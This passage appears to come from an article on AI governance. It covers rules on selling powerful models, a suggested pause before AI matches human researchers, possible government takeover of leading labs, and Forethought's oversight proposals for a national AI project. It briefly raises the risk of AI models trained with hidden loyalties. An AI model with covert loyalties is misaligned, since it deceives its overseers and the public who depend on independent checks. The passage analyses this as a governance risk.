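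The sales rule would stop a company from keeping an ability secret for long. But it would have required Anthropic to put Mythos 5 on general sale, even though Anthropic had judged its hacking ability too dangerous for general sale. Selling only to approved buyers, including rival companies' security teams and several parts of government, would be safer. Those buyers would still be at a disadvantage, because the company could run many more copies on its own computers than it sold to anyone else.

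In a comment on Cotra's essay, Nate Sharpe asked whether it would be better to stop before AI can match human researchers at improving AI. That would avoid these choices, but every leading company would have to agree. Another commenter, writing as Linch, thought it more likely that a government would take over the leading companies, partly or completely. The executive branch would then decide what their models were trained to do, giving the president control of the companies supplying the AI as well as the army.

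Forethought acknowledges that a single national project could slow the AI race and protect model weights better, but such a project would leave no comparable company to check its models for hidden loyalties. If a government insists on one, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee it, and several organisations to sell access to its models. The overseers would need technical experts whom the project could not dismiss, and a legislature could hire them before the project began.
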